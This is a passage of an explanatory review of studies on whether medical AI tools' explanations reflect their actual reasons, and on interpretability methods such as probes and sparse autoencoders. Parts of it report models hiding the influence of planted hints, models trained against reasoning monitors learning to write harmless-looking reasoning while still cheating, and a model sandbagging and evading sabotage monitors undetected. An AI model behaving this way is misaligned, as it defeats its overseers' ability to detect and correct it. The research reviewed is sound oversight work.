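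The team's experiment with hints provides better evidence. They added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of the cases. The models had mostly given different answers without the hint, so explanations that didn't mention it left out the main cause of the change. The team searched for mentions with a word-matching program, which may have missed subtle ones.

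A tool misled by an old note in the woman's record might likewise give only her symptoms as the reason. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that models' chains of thought usually mentioned a misleading sentence even when their final answers did not. If the vendor shows the full reasoning, a psychiatrist might therefore learn more from it than from the short explanation beside the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, which lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The same method had little effect on the three newer models that Afolabi and colleagues tested. When the correct answer in the examples was always B, these models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

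### Correct answers with doubtful reasons

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions with three measures:

- The Explanation Stability Index measures how similar a model's explanations are when it answers the same question ten times.
- The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts that change the answer when the researchers delete them from the question.
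- The Perturbation Stability Score measures how often the answer stays the same when another model rewords the question without changing the facts.

On average, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when Bolla and colleagues deleted them. Surprisingly, correct answers had a lower causal score than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). The team suggests that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then produce plausible clinical reasons for them.

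Uncertainty could explain the result just as well. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any edit, and answers of that kind are also more often wrong. They would then score high for "faithfulness" merely because they were unstable. The study's other results fit this explanation. The causal score was highest on questions where a model's answers already varied from run to run, and harmless rewording changed many answers too:

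| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

Rewording changed just over 22% of the answers on average across the six models, almost the same share as deleting a supposedly important fact. Only GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma changed their answers clearly more often after deletions than after rewording. The causal score doesn't account for answers that would have changed anyway, so it can't separate the effect of a concept from ordinary instability.

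The paper's worked example, about a newborn whose mother took lithium during pregnancy, raises a further doubt. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and also cited the syndrome as one of its concepts. The researchers count the syndrome as a cause of the answer, but the paper's summary of the case does not mention it, so it is unclear what they deleted.

Symptoms had the lowest causal score of the named types of concept. Deleting a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for anatomical findings. Bolla and colleagues advise caution with explanations based on symptoms, which would include most explanations in psychiatry. However, several symptoms often point to the same answer, so deleting one may change little even if the model uses them all.

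The study better supports a more modest warning: if a second model also recommends quetiapine for the woman, the psychiatrist can't assume that it does so for the same reasons. Pairs of models chose the same answer about 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of that low overlap may come from models using different names for the same finding.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

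Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests based on tricks and reasoning errors stop being informative as models improve. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model cites a man's age as a reason for diagnosing heart disease, the observer might expect a different answer for a younger man with the same symptoms. The measure compares the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

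gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, some drawn from data on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. At least three of the five models that served as observers were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence that the explanations are not simply made up, because it suggests they contain some information about the particular model that another capable model could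 not have provided.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and the reason it gave was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

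When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading about education and occupation than about race or sex. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant facts. Matton and colleagues had found that explanations concealed the influence of social characteristics more often, but they tested older models and used questions that invite stereotypes.

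The cases in this experiment were short lists of facts with a yes-or-no answer, and the paired cases differed in at most two facts. A psychiatric history is longer and less tidy, but the psychiatrist can still use the method by reading the tool's explanation, guessing what it would advise if the two spells were left out, and then running the case without them. A wrong guess would be a reason to distrust the explanation.

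### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its answer. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must make a difference, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important cause, and the steps must be sound. They are less strict about soundness, since a faithful account of unsound reasoning would include the unsound steps.

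Models often fail to meet these conditions. A model may write down the wrong length for a triangle's side and use the right length a few lines later without correcting itself, so some of the work must have happened outside the text. When researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school.

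Barez and colleagues think the design of the models makes gaps between stated and actual reasons likely. A model performs many calculations in parallel, and several routes can lead to the same answer, but its text describes one step at a time. This redundancy also makes deletion tests harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same after researchers delete a step, that step may still have contributed to the original answer, because another route could have taken over.

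They also examined how other researchers use chain of thought. Of 1,000 papers on the subject, 21.7% relied on the reasoning text as an account of what the model was actually doing, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, although people checked the medical papers, and 35 is a small sample. The results still suggest that some medical researchers rely on reasoning text more than the evidence justifies.

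One reply is that an unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor. A model might reach the right diagnosis because the case resembles one in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient, and if it holds, the doctor has grounds for the diagnosis regardless of how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues accept this but warn that such explanations could hide a systematic error.

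Another reply is that models need their written steps to solve hard problems, so the text helps produce the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) offers some support. It describes a test that deletes one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning, whereas Afolabi and colleagues deleted words from the question. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the sentences were necessary 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on the sixth, MedQA. Perhaps the model could often recall the answer to an exam question without working it out.

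Reasoning text can also help people catch errors even when it is incomplete. If the tool writes that the woman has "no history of raised mood", the psychiatrist can see that it missed or dismissed the two spells. That is a good reason to check the advice, whether or not the sentence influenced it. But the psychiatrist learns much less from reasoning with no obvious mistake, because the real cause of the advice may be missing from the text.

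Barez and colleagues support this use, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. They mainly disagree with people who treat the text as proof of how the model works. They also describe a danger in trying to improve the text. When Bowen Baker and colleagues trained models with rewards that depended on a monitor's reading of their reasoning, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. A vendor that trained its tool to give reasons psychiatrists approve of might similarly make the reasons more convincing but no more faithful.

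### A newer model that is harder to monitor

Developers read models' reasoning, or have other models read it, to look for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, because reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out the facts that a monitor needs.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

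OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary text, and it says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the reported findings concerned medical advice, so they do not show that Astra would conceal its reasons for choosing a drug.

The trend may still continue. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which lets the model pass its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the idea further, until people could not read the reasoning steps at all. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring even better in some tests. Computing demands may add to the pressure. According to Inc. Russia's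 second-hand account of OpenAI's research, a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

If a hospital audits its tool by reading the chain of thought, that text could therefore become less useful after the vendor changes the underlying model. Altering details of a case and comparing the tool's answers would still work, because this method requires only the answers.

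### From exam questions to psychiatric cases

Matton, Afolabi, Bolla and their colleagues all drew their medical questions from MedQA. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain why exam questions are a poor substitute for clinical work. They cite research in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse.

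Models also do worse when they must revise a judgement as new facts arrive. Jiang and colleagues describe a test of ten models on 750 such questions. The models scored well below their usual exam results and revised their judgements too sharply, seldom answering that a new fact made no difference. In another study, 21 models were best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at the early stage, when several possibilities should have stayed open. The woman's psychiatrist is at that early stage, because ordinary depression and bipolar disorder are both still possible.

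An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, only one of which is correct, whereas a psychiatrist has to find the facts by talking to the patient and may have several reasonable treatments to choose from. Having several reasonable answers makes faithfulness harder to measure. If deleting a symptom changes a model's advice from sertraline to escitalopram, another antidepressant of the same type, a simple count of changed answers would include it, although most psychiatrists would consider the two recommendations much alike.

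It is hard to say whether explanations would be more or less faithful in psychiatry. The models in Bolla and colleagues' study had higher causal scores on hard questions than on easy ones, perhaps because their answers depended more on the details or were less certain. But McCalla and colleagues found that race and sex affected diagnoses mainly in ambiguous cases, and an explanation might well omit those influences.

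There appears to be no published test of this kind that uses psychiatric cases. The nearest example is the eating disorder question, which is a single exam item. Jiang and colleagues call faithfulness the weakest part of the field and found only one clinical study that tested it by deleting facts. That count is too low, but such studies are rare.

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) compares models' explanations of social media posts with clinical reasoning and calls the agreement faithfulness. However, an explanation could match clinical reasoning perfectly without describing how the model reached its answer. *DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks videos for signs of depression. Its developers hid words related to depression to see how the results changed, and five psychiatrists reviewed the system's evidence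 and reasoning for 30 videos. The psychiatrists could spot mistakes, such as treating a general remark about suicide risk as the speaker's own experience, but they could not tell from the text which evidence had determined the result.

A proper test could start with cases like the woman's. Researchers would run each case many times to learn how often the advice varies when nothing in the case has changed, then delete related facts one at a time and together. Clinicians would decide beforehand which changes of treatment count as different advice. Researchers could then check whether the tool's explanations mention the facts whose removal changed the advice, including any that a psychiatrist would not want it to use.

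## Studies of the internal workings of medical language models

Deleting the two spells and rerunning the case can show that the spells changed the tool's advice, but not how. The model might have recognized past hypomania and picked quetiapine because it treats bipolar disorder. Or it might have picked quetiapine because it causes drowsiness and the case says "hardly slept". This woman would get the same advice either way, but a tool that worked the second way would give bad advice for patients who merely sleep badly. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the numbers the model computes between reading the case and naming the drug.

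### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, the numbers computed at a given layer. To look for past hypomania, they might run 1,000 case descriptions through the model, half of which include a past hypomanic episode, and record the activity at the middle layer. The probe learns a weight for each number and uses the weighted sum to estimate the probability that the case included such an episode. Training the probe does not change the model.

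Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers placed inside the network. They point out that a probe can detect information without explaining how the model uses it. For example, probes might detect the patient's age or the writer's use of American spelling from the network's activity, even if neither affects which drug the model recommends.

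A probe can also detect something other than its intended target. If every hypomanic case in the collection mentions short nights, the probe may detect only short nights. Researchers would need comparison cases of short sleep without hypomania, such as that of a nurse who hardly slept because of night shifts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train a probe must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder lets them search without choosing specific concepts first. It is a small separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A feature is a pattern in the activity that tends to accompany a recognisable concept. A single number in the activity seldom corresponds to one concept, because the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers at each layer and uses each number for many of them.

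O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, set out the standard equations. Call the activity at one token h. The encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder adds the features together to make an approximate copy, ĥ:

z = σ(W h + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

W, c and b are learned numbers, σ sets negative values to zero, and each d is the pattern for one feature. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

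loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The reconstruction term, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the squared difference between the activity and its copy. The sparsity term grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. O'Neill and his co-authors use a variant that penalizes the number of active features instead.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "slept very little" is (1, 0), "unusual energy" is (0, 1) and "hypomania" is (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero and the activity is (1.3, 1.5), the autoencoder could describe it in two ways:

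| Description | Copy | Reconstruction term | Loss if λ = 0.05 | Loss if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypomania at strength 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.040 |
| Little sleep at 1.3, energy at 1.5 | (1.3, 1.5) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.028 |

With the larger λ, the loss is lower when a single feature represents hypomania, even though the copy is slightly inaccurate. With the smaller λ, the loss is lower when separate features represent the two symptoms. Whether researchers find a hypomania feature therefore depends partly on the λ they chose.

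The features come without names, so researchers, or another language model, label each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats such a label as a hypothesis. The label gains support if it correctly predicts whether new passages will activate the feature, including near misses such as the nurse on night shifts.

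### Steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by changing it inside the model, which is called steering. When they remove the feature completely, they call it ablation. If z′ is the list of strengths after the change, the new activity is:

h′ = h + (z′₁ − z₁)d₁ + … + (z′_m − z_m)d_m

In the small example, removing hypomania leaves (0.1, −0.1), the part of the activity that the dictionary had not captured. Lamsiyah and her co-authors explain that it matters to keep this remainder. If researchers replace the original activity with an edited copy, they also remove the remainder, so they can't tell which of the two changes affected the answer.

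In the woman's case, researchers could remove a feature for past hypomania and see whether the probability of quetiapine fell, say from 0.6 to 0.3. They could also add the feature to a case without past hypomania. They would make random changes of the same size for comparison, since any large disturbance might alter the advice.

Even a well-controlled result can mislead. The survey describes a counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues that could also arise here. One part of the model's activity might vary with past hypomania but have no connection to the choice of drug, while another part might be able to change the drug but be inactive in ordinary use. An edit that combined the two would change the advice through a pathway the model does not normally use. Redundancy can also hide an effect, as in the deletion tests, because a model that represents the hypomanic episodes in two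 places may give the same advice when researchers remove one of those representations.

### Circuit tracing

In circuit tracing, researchers try to find the chain of features that leads from particular input words to a particular output word. They first substitute transcoders for the parts of the network that are hardest to interpret. Transcoders do roughly the same calculation as the parts they replace, but using features. Researchers then estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones, discard the weak connections and test the rest by suppressing features in the original model.

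In a medical example published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. Prompted for one further symptom to ask about, the model named visual disturbances. The researchers found features inside the model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can disturb vision, although the answer had not mentioned it. When they suppressed those features, the model named loss of appetite instead. They reported that they gained satisfying insight from such traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

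A convincing trace of the woman's case would run from the words about the two spells to a feature for past hypomania, then to bipolar disorder and finally to quetiapine. Suppressing an earlier feature should weaken the later ones. A route from "hardly slept" to a feature for sedating drugs would support the other account. The model might well use both routes, and researchers would then have to estimate how much each contributed.

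### Diagnoses inside eleven open models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, followed much of this sequence with real medical notes. They studied five Qwen and six Gemma models, each with 4 to 30 billion publicly available weights. The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database, and each had a diagnosis code assigned by a trained coder. The team grouped the codes into the 17 broad disease chapters of ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. They used half of the 8,617 notes to find features and the other half to test them.

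The researchers scored each feature by the probability that it was stronger in a note from the right chapter than in a note from another, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best single features scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes that used all the activity scored 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models.

To check what the features responded to, the team tested the ten best for each chapter on other texts. In the Qwen models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten on average, and a full note from the neighbouring chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6. The second result is more informative because those notes are as long as notes from the features' own chapter.

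For the steering test, the models had to choose a note's chapter from a list, and the researchers added the pattern for the correct chapter to the activity. They also tried random patterns of the same size, because these would show how much of the effect came from disturbance alone. The figures for six of the models are:

| Model | Probability of the correct chapter | Change after steering, in points | Change beyond random patterns, in points |
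|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.8 | +6.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Random patterns made the model worse in the rows where the last column is larger than the one before it. The change was positive in all 11 models, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress, but for two of the Gemma models the margin of error includes zero, and in MedGemma-4B random patterns did slightly better than the right one. The evidence that the models use these features is good for the Qwen family but weak for much of the Gemma family.

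The best layer for reading a diagnosis differed from the best layer for changing the answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a diagnosis could be read almost equally well at two layers, but steering at one moved the answer more than ten times as far as steering at the other. A probe could therefore detect past hypomania at a layer where that information hardly affects the choice of drug.

Steering three of the models as they wrote free-text diagnoses produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred notes. In the multiple-choice task, telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but prompting, the simpler method, produced the larger gains.

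The team also tested whether activity predicted which answers clinicians preferred. An orthopaedic surgeon in training and a medical student compared pairs of answers about bones, joints and muscles. Their choices matched the prediction 56% of the time, which could easily be chance. Agreement rose to 76% on the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity, but that quarter includes only about 50 judgements.

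The summaries in the study still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a feature could respond to a diagnosis that a doctor had already written down. The bare-diagnosis test is evidence against simple word-matching, but removing the section would have been a better control. The printed list gives the wrong codes for 11 of the 17 chapters. For example, it puts circulatory diseases at 460 to 519, which are the ICD-9 codes for respiratory diseases. The chapter counts add up to 9,217 notes, not 8,617. These may be slips in the appendix, but if the team sorted the notes by those ranges, many labels would be wrong.

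Mental disorders have the right codes, but they share a single chapter that covers conditions from dementia to alcohol dependence. ICD-9 puts bipolar disorder and major depression under the same three-digit code, 296. A feature for that chapter could not show whether a model had distinguished the woman's possible bipolar disorder from ordinary depression.

### Race inside healthcare models

Experiments that change a patient's race can show biased advice, but only for the cases and labels researchers choose to test. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for racial bias inside two small models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They trained a probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to tell Black patients' discharge summaries from white patients', though only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

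In both models, the most predictive feature responded to words such as "African American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Researchers could find the link with imprisonment without having to suspect it first, which is an advantage over altering one label at a time.

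Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models had to state the patient's race first, and they usually wrote that the patient was Black when the first feature was strengthened, but none of their reasoning gave race as a factor.

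Those increases appeared when the researchers strongly amplified the feature, so they don't measure how much race affects the models' outputs in ordinary use. The differences were smaller when the researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into real notes. The odds that the models classified a patient as at risk were higher for Black patients than for white patients, by about 16% for cocaine abuse, 20% for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 67% for fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb.

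Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. The models had to invent a patient with a given condition, and the researchers counted how many of the patients were Black:

| Condition | No correction | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

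The correction mostly failed on realistic tasks, in which the models judged risk from real hospital notes or decided whether a patient should have pain relief. Removing seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger had no effect on the racial difference in three of five tests. For fibroids, it reduced the excess odds only from about 67% to 58%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the models too ready to say "yes" for white patients.

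Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in longer cases the models mix race with clinical concepts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), which they wrote earlier with three colleagues, fits this explanation. The team copied activity from one run of a model into another to change the sex or race of an invented patient. Changing one layer strongly affected sex, but race required changing several together. If race is spread across layers and tied to features for real illnesses, removing every trace of it could also remove information that the model needs for a diagnosis.

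Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) studied how MedGemma-27B accepts a user's wrong hint and then makes up a medical reason for it. They found that this tendency was also highly distributed. A vendor is therefore unlikely to find one feature for "deferring to an old note" that it could switch off.

### Dictionaries built for medicine

Most published dictionaries are built from general text. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this wastes a dictionary's limited capacity on common, generic patterns. They trained autoencoders on 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activity from one layer of the same two Gemma-2 models. Their dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variation in activity than general dictionaries of the same size. The features included narrow concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

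The gain is real but not surprising, because a specialized dictionary should do better on the kind of text it was trained on. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. Doctors' notes about a patient's sleep, mood and past behaviour are a different kind of text, so a psychiatric tool would probably need a dictionary trained on them.

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) used clinical notes. They altered cancer cases in 355 systematic ways and gave them to GPT-5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B. Changing only the prompt's format could shift the models' accuracy in judging how advanced a cancer was by more than 50%. The models also gave definite answers when a case contained too little information.

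To study the cause, Modi and colleagues trained autoencoders on 50,000 notes. In MedGemma, the strongest features tracked the particular words in a note, while weaker ones tracked their meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread the information evenly across its features. The team thinks this difference explains why the models responded differently to retrieved material, but the evidence is limited to two models that also differ in many other ways. In practice, a psychiatrist who saw only MedGemma's strongest features for the woman's case might get little more than her own wording back.

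Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied a sparse autoencoder to MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with written reports. A second model, MedGemma, named each feature based on the X-rays that activated it most, then used the name to pick out matching images from a mixed set, a task where guessing would be right half the time. MedGemma was right 70% to 82% of the time for 21 of the named features, while only two of MedCLIP's original neurons reached that range. The highest-scoring feature was for severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air.

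The dictionary had 8,192 features and MedCLIP had only 512 numbers, so a higher count is unsurprising. About 30% of the features never became active. Of the 21, several describe nearly the same finding and two describe a normal X-ray. Scores fell when the researchers shuffled the names, so the names carried some information. But MedGemma both supplied the labels and graded them, so it could make the same mistake in both steps. Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to check the features.

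### Unstable features and missing activity

A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature is real. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, labelled as highway development, responded to blood vessels and dialysis, apparently because of words like "bypass". They relabelled the features using another language model and clinical text. The new labels were more sensible but still machine-generated.

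O'Neill and colleagues cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned substantially different features when only their random starting values differed. For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for hypomania, while another might split it between features for sleeplessness and energy.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a new dictionary gave chapter patterns very similar to those from an older one, with an average similarity of 0.84 out of 1. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about individual features than it seems because of how the team made the patterns. For each chapter, they averaged the features in its notes, subtracted the average for all other notes and converted the result back into activity. Any two dictionaries that reproduce the activity well will give similar results from this calculation, even if they have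 no feature in common.

Autoencoders also leave part of a model's activity unexplained, which researchers call "dark matter". O'Neill and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough, although a dictionary of 34 million features contained features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A model might therefore represent past hypomania even if researchers found no feature for it.

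Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well on measures of interpretability as those trained on real models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good average score is poor evidence that the features describe what a model has learned. The specific tests with neighbouring diagnoses, shuffled labels and random patterns are more informative.

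### Closed weights and updates

All these methods need access to a model's weights or internal activity. OpenAI has not published those of GPT-5, so Modi and colleagues could report on its answers but not on its features. Perlis and colleagues built their tool for bipolar depression on GPT-4 Turbo, which had the same limitation. A hospital can either buy access to a closed model and rely on the developer's own examination of it, or choose an open model.

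Findings about a model may also stop applying when the vendor changes it. Sawant and Krejčí describe the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They write that if it were false, efforts to understand these models would be practically doomed, because researchers would have to start over with every network.

Evidence is mixed on whether a dictionary trained on a general model still works on a medical version of it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, report that dictionaries trained on Gemma carry over to MedGemma-4B, its medical version. MedGemma-4B changed its answers to 14.6% of 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays when the questions were rephrased, an inconsistency that such a dictionary could help explain. But Vaidyanathan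 and colleagues used the parent model's dictionary on MedGemma-4B and found no steering effect beyond chance, and they suspect that the dictionary may be the cause. After an update, a hospital would have to repeat at least the steering tests before relying on old findings.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes a method that needs neither a dictionary nor labels from another model. The Jacobian lens translates activity into words that the model is inclined to produce, now or later. The researchers measure how a small change in the activity h at one layer changes the activity at the last layer, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The model already has a table, U, that converts its final activity into a score for every token.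 Apart from a rescaling step, the lens is:

token scores = U J h

The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list. In one example, a user mentioned taking a hazardous amount of Tylenol and added "my pain is gone". While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still processing that sentence, the lens produced words that indicated danger. When applied to the same model before its training as an assistant, the lens produced only words like "pain" and "feels".

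The lens can also detect a conflict that doesn't appear in the text. The researchers wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for the option in 88% of cases. If drug recommendations worked the same way, a model could write a confident paragraph in favour of quetiapine despite internal activity that conflicted with that choice.

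The paper calls the lens an imperfect tool. It is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version handles only concepts that fit in one token, which may exclude a word like "hypomania". Anthropic's plain-language summary adds that most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the activity the lens reads. If a model recalls the link between hypomania and bipolar disorder as a simple fact, the lens might not show it.

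### The dispute over their promise

In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) say that autoencoders may be essential for using language models safely in medicine, because they could reveal how a model reasons and where it might fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues go further and say that anyone evaluating a model as a medical device must examine its internal activity as well as its answers. The best argument for their view is the race feature, which turned up in notes most of which never mentioned race, while the models' written reasoning did not mention it.

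Completely explaining one piece of advice is a much larger task. The Qwen dictionaries in the study of diagnoses allow 100 active features for each token at each layer. A case description of 1,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers would therefore have 4 million active features before the model began its answer, not counting the connections between them. Researchers have to select a few features based on what they already suspect. They may still be able to answer a narrow question, such as whether past hypomania affected the model's choice of drug.

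Lamsiyah and colleagues advise trying simpler methods before autoencoders. They suggest an ordinary probe for researchers who know what they are looking for, and a direction taken straight from the model's internal activity for those who want to control its output. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, such a direction scored 84.5 and an autoencoder scored 42.3, although the two pipelines also differed in other ways. Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. One method for improving a model's recognition of positive and negative opinions raised its score by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 with another.

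The survey finds autoencoders most useful for discovery, when researchers want to compare many concepts without choosing them first. In a psychiatric tool, they might reveal a feature for the patient's accent, insurance or previous ward that no one had suspected of influencing the tool's advice. Researchers would then have to change that detail in real cases and see whether the advice changed.

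## Studies of the internal workings of models in therapeutic conversations

Suppose the woman in the invented case also talks to a chatbot at home most nights. On the first evening it sympathizes with her about her sleep. Two weeks later she writes that she has stopped seeing friends because only the chatbot understands her, and it thanks her for her trust. A psychiatrist might find nothing alarming in any single reply, but together the replies encourage her to withdraw from other people.

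Tests with one question and one answer miss harm that develops over a conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides conversations about delusions into phases. In turns 4 to 6 the user voices early delusional ideas, and in turns 7 to 9 the user holds them more firmly and treats the chatbot as their only confidant. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labels every turn in 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older people. In mental health check-ins, the assistant rarely strayed from its role at the start but strayed in 20% of turns about three-quarters of the way through.

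Measurements of a chatbot's internal activity might show that it is leaving its intended role, agreeing with a delusion, or missing signs of a crisis. These measurements are useful only if they detect problems that a person or program reading the conversation would miss, or detect problems sooner or with fewer resources.

### Drift along the Assistant axis

Developers train a general model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activity while it answered 240 questions. The Assistant axis is the model's average activity when it responds as the ordinary assistant minus its average activity when it fully plays other roles. A high value on the axis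 means the model is behaving much like the assistant its developers trained.

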